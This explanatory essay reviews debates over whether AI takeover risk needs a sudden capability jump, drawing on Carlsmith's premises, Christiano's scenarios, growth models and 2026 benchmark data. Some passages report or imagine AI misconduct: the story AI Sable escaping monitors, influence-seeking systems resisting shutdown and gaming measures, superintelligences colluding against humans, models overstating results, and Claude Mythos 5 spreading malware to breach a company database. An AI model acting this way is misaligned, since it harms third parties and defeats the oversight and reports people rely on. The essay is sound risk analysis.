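In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier (2025) argues that the book does rely on a sudden leap. She thinks that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one shot, because later systems will resemble current ones enough for today's research to be useful. In her view, the claim that there is only one shot assumes that studying current AI can't teach us anything about superintelligence. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagrees and finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain without "some radical discontinuity".

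Max Harms, an AI safety researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (IABIED is the book's initials). He compares superintelligence to an asteroid discovered so late that people have only one chance to deflect it, even though everything they have learned from earlier spaceflight is relevant. He likewise thinks current safety research is relevant but insufficient.

Harms is right that the number of attempts differs from the amount of useful experience, but Collier's objection about certainty still stands. In her answer to Harms, she withdrew the claim that the book needs an intelligence explosion, though she continued to think that its scenario needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. She accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares's case might be plausible without one, and she would have agreed with a book that called the chance of everyone dying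 unacceptably high.

She also doubts that there is a fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world. A takeover might depend on biological experiments that take a long time however clever the AI is, and on how people and other AI systems respond. The line at 75 in the example above could therefore move. Better defences might raise it to 90 and give the company another year or two, but they would have to keep improving as fast as AI does to keep it from ever crossing the line.

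Collier and Harms also disagree about the book's fictional takeover, in which a company lets its new AI, Sable, think for sixteen hours overnight on a vast number of chips, and Sable works out how to escape. Collier reads this as an AI suddenly acquiring completely new abilities and desires. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately depicted an AI that cannot improve itself much until it has disempowered humanity. Another reader pointed out that AI models in the book had already had similar thoughts in 2024, and Sable was the first that could act on them.

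Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, has a wish to escape that has precedents, but one night it also develops a new way of thinking that its developers' monitoring tools cannot follow. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris notes that a real company would probably have increased the number of chips in stages. He expects that the story would still have ended badly if the company was careless. The plot therefore does not need the sudden change, but because the story includes one, it is a poor way to show that the argument works without it.

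### MacAskill's objection

The philosopher William MacAskill made a related criticism in a short review, which *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length. ("FOOM" is a nickname for an intelligence explosion.) He complains that the book skips the period between current models and strong superintelligence. He thinks large, sudden leaps in intelligence now look unlikely, though AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence within months or years.

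MacAskill considers that period crucial because people could use vast amounts of AI labour to make the next generation of AI safe. They would first align an AI slightly below human level, which means giving it the aims they intended. That AI would help them align a human-level one, which would help with its successor, and so on. Yudkowsky has argued that gradual progress is of little value if the first failure is fatal. MacAskill calls this misguided and cites Christiano, who agrees that people have to succeed on the first "critical" try but thinks they can learn from experiments before it.

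Yudkowsky answers that a plan to use some AI systems to control others must also work the first time. He expects several superintelligences to reach an agreement among themselves that leaves humans out. This shows that there would still be a point of no return even with AI systems helping, but it doesn't rule out that their help would make people more likely to pass that point safely.

MacAskill also suggests making deals with AI systems that have the wrong aims. A cautious AI might prefer a guaranteed payment to a gamble between taking over the world and being shut down. A superintelligence that was certain to win would have no reason to accept, but MacAskill says this certainty assumes a "discontinuous jump to godlike capabilities". This part of the dispute does depend on a jump, or at least on the AI being far stronger than its opponents. Harms, in *Max Harms's Shortform*, replies that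 leaving humans in charge would also be risky for the AI, since they might replace it. People would also need to be able to tell whether the AI was lying when it agreed.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, repeated the claim that current work is insufficient in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of that, given help from near-human AI and any extra time that people might gain. One reader asked in turn how anyone could be confident that the work would be enough. Someone who predicts almost certain extinction has to show that the work will fail, while someone who wants to proceed has to show that it will very probably succeed. MacAskill's alternative is that the risk of takeover is high but not extreme, for example between 1% and 40%.

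### How much carries over, and how much time there is

Shlegeris identifies the missing premise most clearly. He largely accepts that a superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But by the time anyone builds one, researchers may have years of experience with powerful AI and a lot of help from it. The book's conclusion follows only if these differences don't matter, and he says Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend that assumption.

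Readers of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay made a similar point in the comments. One compared the dispute to an artist asking whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent. Telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer her question, because she needs to know how much it will bring in.

Some invented figures show how much the outcome depends on how often safety methods carry over to new generations of AI and how many failures developers catch. Suppose that ten generations lie beyond the point of no return, and that safety methods have a 95% chance of carrying over to each. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If developers can also catch and correct four out of five failures before they do any harm, each step succeeds 99% of the time and all ten succeed about 90% of the time. But if the methods carry over only half the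 time and nobody catches the failures, the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.1%, and the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is nearly right. The steps might not be independent, since a method that works on the first generation beyond the point of no return may well work on later ones too.

Past failures of safety training give some reason for pessimism. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and users got around the training by asking in Portuguese. But one participant in the discussion with Barak observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions are dangerous only if they differ in a way that matters, and an AI's ability to win is an obvious candidate for such a difference.

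Harms thinks that an AI close to being "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct it, might not seize power even when it could, and that developers could gradually improve it. He says MacAskill's review changed his mind about this. But he doubts that companies will be careful enough to produce such an AI, so he thinks the outcome also depends on how competent they are.

More time at each step lets developers find and correct more failures. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, it will make three to five years of progress, measured at the current rate, in one year. Developers would have between ten weeks and four months for each year's worth of progress. He puts the probability of a much larger acceleration at 10–20%. If AI made ten years of progress in one, developers would have about five weeks. AI could also speed up safety research, but some of that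 research consists of watching how systems behave over long periods, which is hard to do faster.

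## Whether AI capability jumps: models and measurements

### Jumps in past technologies

How much time developers get depends on how AI capability grows. The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how often progress jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last expanded in 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 cases that might contain a jump, from pyramids to cotton gins.

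AI Impacts measured each discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate, minus the years that had passed since the previous data point. It called a discontinuity large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to leave little doubt about the discontinuity.

Ten events were both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a new superconductor. The advance from nuclear weapons equalled about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight.

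About a third of the trends contained a jump of this kind, but on average only 1.4% of new data points produced one. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to jump, so these figures are upper bounds for technology in general. In the two AI cases, neither AlexNet, a celebrated image-recognition program from 2012, nor any chess program between 1984 and 2018 made a jump of more than ten years.

Some of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aeroplanes became faster every year but could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, in 1919, they were already around four times as fast as the best liners. The speed record for crossing the ocean jumped by centuries of progress at the earlier rate, but neither the speed nor the range of aeroplanes had to jump, and someone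 watching both trends could have predicted the new record.

A huge jump can also have modest effects. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and apparently never filled its holds. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

AI Impacts found no convincing reason to expect AI to jump in capability more often than other technologies, though it considers the matter open. One argument for a jump is that developers could copy the first human-level AI onto vast numbers of computers at once. The group replies that the same is true of any software. A new audio player, for example, also spreads quickly, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse.

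The survey includes only jumps of at least ten years' progress, which limits what it can show about AI. If AI capability doubles every year, a ten-year jump makes a system 1,024 times as capable as the trend predicts. A two-year jump makes it four times as capable, which could easily invalidate a company's safety tests but would not appear in the survey. The history is therefore evidence against an enormous leap like the one in the "brain in a box" scenario, but much weaker evidence against smaller ones.

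### Acceleration without a jump

Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought study a different possibility, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster while the supply of computer chips stays roughly constant. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many models of this process depend on a number, r, which describes how quickly returns to research diminish.

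In a simple version, the level of software S grows as cumulative research input I to the power r:

S ∝ I^r

To double S, researchers have to multiply I by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But if AI does the research, and software that is twice as good does it twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last. Progress therefore accelerates if r is greater than 1 and slows if r is less than 1.

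| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Six doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 63 years |

None of these paths contains a jump, because software passes through every level. This is true even with r = 2, when the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 41 months. Bostrom's formula behaves similarly when each improvement makes the next one easier. The model is therefore relevant to whether takeoff is fast, but not to whether capability jumps.

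A fuller model by Davidson and Houlden adds several parameters, including the distance to the limits of software and the diminishing returns from having many AI researchers work in parallel. The limits determine how far an acceleration could go, and the diminishing returns raise the value of r needed for progress to accelerate. For example, if doubling the AI workforce made research only 1.5 times as fast, r would have to exceed about 1.7.

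Nobody can observe r directly, so researchers often estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency is the performance that developers get from a given amount of computation. Davidson discusses one way this method could overestimate r. Some new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, and companies have been making their runs larger every year. They could not do this during a software explosion, because they would have roughly the same chips throughout.

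He illustrates the correction with invented figures. A company trains a model with 10^25 calculations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 calculations to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. But when the company runs the new algorithms with 10^25 calculations, they perform only as well as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10^25, so the relevant gain is 2.5-fold. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, which is about a quarter smaller after this correction, enough to reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

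Davidson expects the real correction to be small, since companies probably compare their algorithms every few months and their training runs don't grow much in that time. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle this. Until they do, an estimate of r slightly above 1 is weak evidence for an explosion.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. The growth rate itself would have to keep rising for a long time, and fast growth often levels off. In 1960, researchers fitted an accelerating curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

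Thorstad expects AI progress to level off partly because good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He also cites Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware capacity every two years. The productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up that pace only by vastly increasing its research effort. He thinks the growing difficulty comes from the problems themselves and would therefore remain if machines replaced human researchers.

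Davidson's model already includes diminishing returns, however, and the chip figures show that these can be steep without preventing acceleration. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21.5 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, which gives an r of about 5. The formula would predict an explosion if better chips could do all the research needed to design and make their successors, but they can't, and making chips also requires factories. Thorstad's argument still applies if r falls as researchers use up the easier ideas, because an explosion needs r to stay above the threshold through many doublings.

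Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks slow growth. If a tenth of an algorithm's running time goes to parts that nobody can speed up, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. The same limit applies to a research project in which AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before. This limit would rule out an intelligence explosion within days but still allow progress up to ten times as fast as before.

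Computing power for experiments is an obvious possible bottleneck. Better algorithms partly relieve it by letting the same chips run more experiments. Data may be harder to improve automatically. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. An AI excellent at designing algorithms but poor at producing data would miss most of that progress, at least at the small scale they tested.

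These objections are strongest against very fast and prolonged growth. They don't rule out AI slowly surpassing people, which is all Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires and is also enough for gradual displacement.

### Scores on capability tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many AI tests into a single scale. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around that time, companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and made more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

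Epoch AI also compared several measures of progress and found no acceleration in one of them, a set of programming tasks called WeirdML V2 that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent training has not emphasised those conditions, so the acceleration in 2024 may have been narrower than the index suggests. Either way, it was mainly a change in the rate of progress, and the best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, according to a September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI.

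Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At a rate of 14 points a year, any jump was equal to at most about four months of progress, even if the two models had come out on the same day.

The same scores give some evidence of how far one company leads another, which matters for a decisive strategic advantage. Eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. But companies also keep stronger models to themselves, so the public scores can't show how far apart the leaders are.

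Scores on a single test can rise much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup, according to two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but that result isn't comparable with the others.

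Steady improvement can produce a rise of almost 80 percentage points in eight months, even though such a rise looks like a jump. If a model's odds of solving a problem rise by the same factor, about 4.5, every two months, its score goes from 1% to 4%, 17%, 48% and 80%. AI Impacts' method doesn't apply to ARC-AGI-3, because the test was too new to have a trend that models could depart from. The results do show how quickly AI can go from failing at something to doing it well, which is important for anyone who expects a long warning.

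### Whether AI is speeding up its own progress

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic in 2026 with access to some of its unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises its report. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), the researchers estimated that AI use in research could explain about 80% of the acceleration. If both central estimates are right, progress without that extra help would have been 1.2 times as fast as before.

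This is the most direct evidence for the feedback loop in Davidson's model, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to Thorstad's objection, from the public version.

Someone who looked only at public models could also read the data as a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more powerful class of model, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, suggests both a substantial jump at Mythos and a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. This is the recent result closest to a capability discontinuity, but it rests on a handful of models and a trend line that one reader drew.

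The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI assistance caused the speed-up. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, before the company's coding agents were good enough to explain it. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which may be because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Future models should help decide between these explanations, because a new training method would speed up progress once, whereas a strong feedback loop from AI assistance would keep accelerating it.

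### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, compares language models by their loss, a measure that doesn't depend on any set of exam questions. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, a stage called pretraining. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On OpenAI's own computer code, the paper gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. By the usual convention, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

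In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The faster fall was spread over successive models, so it bears on how fast capability might grow but doesn't show that any one system jumped in capability.

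OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. gw (2026) similarly suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of ordinary human research at once. The earlier figures fit this account, since the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement.

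If the change reflects a backlog, progress should slow once OpenAI has used it up. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows Anthropic's loss curve for comparison. That curve also seems to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly, according to the Swedish site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The two companies use different data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

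Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Conversely, METR researchers wrote on 5 December 2026 that the trend in OpenAI's loss changed without a matching change in the ECI or METR's own capability index. They suggest that models differ in how well they use extra written reasoning, which improves test scores but not the loss.

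Abilities can appear suddenly even when loss improves smoothly. OpenAI had given its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began to get groundbreaking results one after another. The company says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Aeroplanes also broke the Atlantic record suddenly, but people could have predicted when they would reach the necessary range. OpenAI thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, which could start the feedback loop in earnest.

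### How much AI research AI can do

In Davidson's model, r matters most once AI does the research, and several tests show how far AI is from that point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its coding agents completed research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. People remained central to the work, so the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes was still in place.

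Success on short tasks doesn't show that an AI can make progress on a hard problem at a reasonable cost. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric*. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve a version that people had already improved many times. The best two made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1%. METR estimated that no model was cheaper than people for budgets above $3,300, and that some weren't cheaper at any budget. Newer models may do better.

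Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) comes closest to testing whether AI could supply the ideas behind a software explosion. Researchers asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but already had information about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also overstated their success in their write-ups. An automated laboratory would have to catch such errors, since later research would otherwise build on improvements that didn't exist.

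## Christiano and Carlsmith on misaligned AI without a jump

As of late 2026, AI has improved quickly but mostly without large jumps, so the arguments that matter most are those that don't depend on one. Two of the best known concern misaligned AI. Paul Christiano, who expected a slow takeoff, told a two-part story in *What failure looks like* (2019). Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out six premises and assigns a probability to each.

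### Goals that people can measure

Machine learning works best on goals that developers can measure quickly, because a system can try many approaches and keep the ones that score well. In Christiano's example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can experiment with many ways of persuading him, but trial and error can't show whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction is easier than improving their lives.

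An example with invented figures shows how a measure can improve when the thing it is meant to track does not. A city has 1,000 crimes a month, and victims report 60% of them. If an AI system prevents a tenth of the crimes, reports fall from 600 to 540. If it instead makes reporting so tedious that victims report only half of the crimes, reports fall to 500, but there are still 1,000 crimes. If the city rewards the system for reducing reports, the system will learn to make reporting tedious.

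Christiano expects this to happen throughout society as AI takes over more decisions. Companies increase their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors grow rich on paper while their advisers persuade them that they are affecting the world. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Then the economy becomes too complicated for them to do this without AI, and the AI that helps them also pursues something measurable. In the end, millions of systems oppose large-scale reform because they score better without it.

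In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People really do get richer for a time, and a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

This story needs AI that is better than people at persuasion and planning, and people who keep giving it goals they can measure, but it doesn't need a sudden jump in capability. It is less clear how bad the result would be. Christiano imagines humanity spreading through the stars with today's values as one weak force among many. He also accepts that people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' goals would be much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

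The most doubtful premise is that people will eventually be unable to improve their measures. As Garfinkel observed about cleaning robots, developers have to make AI that customers like. But this market pressure corrects clumsy systems better than persuasive ones, because a robot's owner can see the torn cushions, while a voter whom an AI has skilfully manipulated may never find out.

### Systems that seek influence

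The other half of Christiano's story is about AI that seeks influence for itself. Training searches an enormous number of possible AI behaviors and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking AI would score well, because doing its job is a good way to gain influence. Developers can't solve this by promoting only systems that seem honest and helpful, since an influence-seeking system would then have reason to seem that way.

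Christiano was unsure how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would give an AI reason to seek influence, and only a narrow range of goals would match what its developers intended. But training changes an AI gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goals before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. He still found it very plausible that developers would get some influence-seeking systems by default.

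Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives reasons to doubt this. An AI could act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, with forecasts and business plans, and never try to control anything else, because that isn't the behaviour it learned. An AI that cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of it has no use for resources that take years to accumulate. These examples show that useful AI need not seek influence, but Christiano's story requires only that some systems seek it and gain influence relative to the rest.

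At first, AI systems that seek influence would gain it by being useful. They would earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice so that people consulted them more often. Now and then one would fail badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or an automated police system might resist being shut down. People would correct these failures, but if they did so promptly, they might never see a medium-sized failure that could persuade them to act on the larger danger. People would also need AI to watch the other AI, and the watchers could be seeking influence too.

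Eventually, society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, influence-seeking systems would gain more from being in control after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the collapse to begin with a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, the disturbance puts others in conditions their training never covered, and frightened people make further mistakes. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but here they would face powerful AI systems they could not get rid of.

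The collapse would be sudden even if AI capability had grown smoothly for decades. Suppose that 101 AI systems run a country's essential services. One will fail, or stop obeying, once one other system has done so, another once two have, and so on up to 100. All of them work normally until a cyberattack knocks out the remaining system. The other 100 then fail one after another, although none has become more capable. If the system that fails after three failures needed four instead, the cascade would stop at three. Someone inspecting the country beforehand would hardly notice the difference, which fits Christiano's remark that people would find the overall risk hard to pin down.

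He also describes a bloodless version. As armies and bureaucracies become more automated, leaders depend on systems they don't understand. One day a general gives an order and nothing happens. The government tries to respond, but its response relies on the same systems.

These endings are social discontinuities. They resemble Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that the turning point depends on how much people rely on AI as well as on how strong the AI is. The argument relies on dependence and correlated failure instead of a jump in capability, and both need evidence. A country that kept manual backups, or bought its systems from many unrelated developers, would be harder to bring down. Christiano warns that reducing dependence might be very expensive. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared handing work to AI with delegating it to 100 billion employees. People would have no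 other way to get the work done, and the system would be strong enough to stop them from taking the work back.

Christiano calls a fast takeoff a key risk factor and says both problems are worse if progress is quick. If progress were quick enough, companies would not have time to spread AI through the economy, and much the same failures would happen inside one laboratory. But he was frightened even by the prospect of a transition lasting several years.

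### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. The AI must also make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand the world well enough to see what it could gain from having power over people. The probabilities below are his, and each is conditional on the premises above it.

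| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, building such AI is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
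| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, in a note that didn't say which premises had changed. He regards all the figures as unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

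Carlsmith gives the third premise 40% because he expects it to be very hard to build AI that wouldn't seek power under any conditions, but thinks developers may not need to. They may only need AI that behaves well under the conditions it will meet, and they can limit both those conditions and the AI's abilities. He could imagine this being fairly easy by the time anyone can build such systems.

Splitting an argument into many steps can make its conclusion look less likely, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. Carlsmith checked for this with a three-premise version, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% also multiply to about 5%. He admits that the check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The six-premise total also leaves out catastrophes that happen even though one of the premises is false. *A Review of the Evidence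 for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its own claims onto Carlsmith's premises and separately lists the precondition that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which would make a treacherous turn easier.

### How speed changes the result

None of Carlsmith's premises is about speed. He does not assume a fast takeoff, a jump above trend, a single leader or AI that improves itself, and he thinks serious risks can arise without any of them. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees even though no single person rules the world, and many AI systems could likewise hold power over people while competing with one another. Grace's outline of the basic case for AI risk similarly requires only that superhuman AI either destroy humanity rapidly or gradually accumulate power and resources.

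Speed matters to Carlsmith because it affects whether people can stop a failure from growing. If AI improves rapidly, people have less time to learn from early failures, society is in greater upheaval, and a lead of a few months gives an actor a bigger advantage. These effects bear most directly on the fifth premise, which he put at only 40%, partly because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than the permanent defeat of humanity, especially if takeoff is slow.

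Changing only that premise gives the following results.

| Fifth premise | Risk of catastrophe by 2070 | Risk once the first four premises have come true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 19% |
| 40% (Carlsmith's figure) | 5.1% | 38% |
| 80% | 10.3% | 76% |

If the fifth premise deserves 20% in a world of slow progress and 80% in a world of fast progress, speed makes a fourfold difference to the total. Even so, the 2.6% chance of permanently losing control under slow progress would be alarming. Speed could also affect the fourth premise, since people who have time to respond to small failures may prevent the trillion-dollar ones. The total is 2.0% with the fourth premise at 50% and the fifth at 20%, and 12.6% with both at 80%.

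The first two premises look much more likely to be true in 2026 than they did in 2021. AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own, and companies are spending vast sums to build better ones. If both premises were certain and the other estimates stayed the same, Carlsmith's total would be 9.9%. Changing the fifth premise as well would make the total 4.9% at 20% and 19.8% at 80%. Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about how hard it is to make AI safe in practice and how well people respond when it isn't.

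### Whether people can fix misalignment early

Garfinkel objected to Bostrom that if AI improves gradually, people should be able to find and fix misalignment while systems are still weak. This objection seems even stronger against Christiano and Carlsmith, who both allow for years of experience with AI before a catastrophe.

Carlsmith accepts much of it. He expects people to catch weak systems lying or trying to break out of test environments, and thinks frightening failures could lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans. People have held back from powerful technologies before. Several countries cut their use of nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have avoided cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons.

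The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that early misalignment might be hard to fix even when people could see it, and that they might keep a system that was "aligned enough" to be useful. He still expected humanity to cope, but mostly out of a general faith in people, and he thought it would be good to have an explanation of how they would do it.

Suppose a company's AI agent earns it $10 million a year and does $1 million of damage through a known fault, so the agent is clearly worth keeping. If new versions double the earnings and triple the damage each year, the agent is still worth keeping after five years, when it earns $320 million and does $243 million of damage. A year later the damage exceeds the earnings, but by then the company may have nobody left who can do the work. If other people bear most of the damage, the company has a reason to keep the agent even longer.

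Carlsmith adds that correcting an AI may stop the bad behaviour without removing its cause. Developers who penalise an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting which behaviour people will catch, so failures may become rarer even if the systems' aims have not improved. He notes that the understanding that makes an AI see the value of power may be much the same as the understanding that lets it see when it would get caught. If so, AI systems would make obvious attempts to gain power for only a short period, even if their capabilities grew gradually.

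Even a warning that everyone believes may not be enough. Garfinkel took some comfort from the early warning about climate change, but Carlsmith finds the comparison sobering. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and politicians began discussing it at high levels in the late 1960s, yet the problem is still getting worse. With AI, a careful developer that accepts extra costs or a weaker product may lose business to a careless one.

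To correct a failure, people have to notice it, understand its cause, find a remedy and get everyone who matters to adopt it. If each of these is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all four happen is 41%. Gradual progress gives people several tries, and with three independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79%. This is a good reason to value slow progress. The benefit disappears if one of the early failures is fatal, and it shrinks if people fail for the same reason each time, such as competition between companies.

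### What developers noticed and corrected in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested these steps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

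In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account, but found a free email service instead. It used the account to upload malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which people install most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed the software, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

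Mythos 5 sought money, accounts and passwords because they would help it finish an exercise, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between models and no attempt to conceal evidence. The incidents are therefore good evidence that capable AI can be reckless, and much weaker evidence for Christiano's fear that it would seek influence for its own sake.

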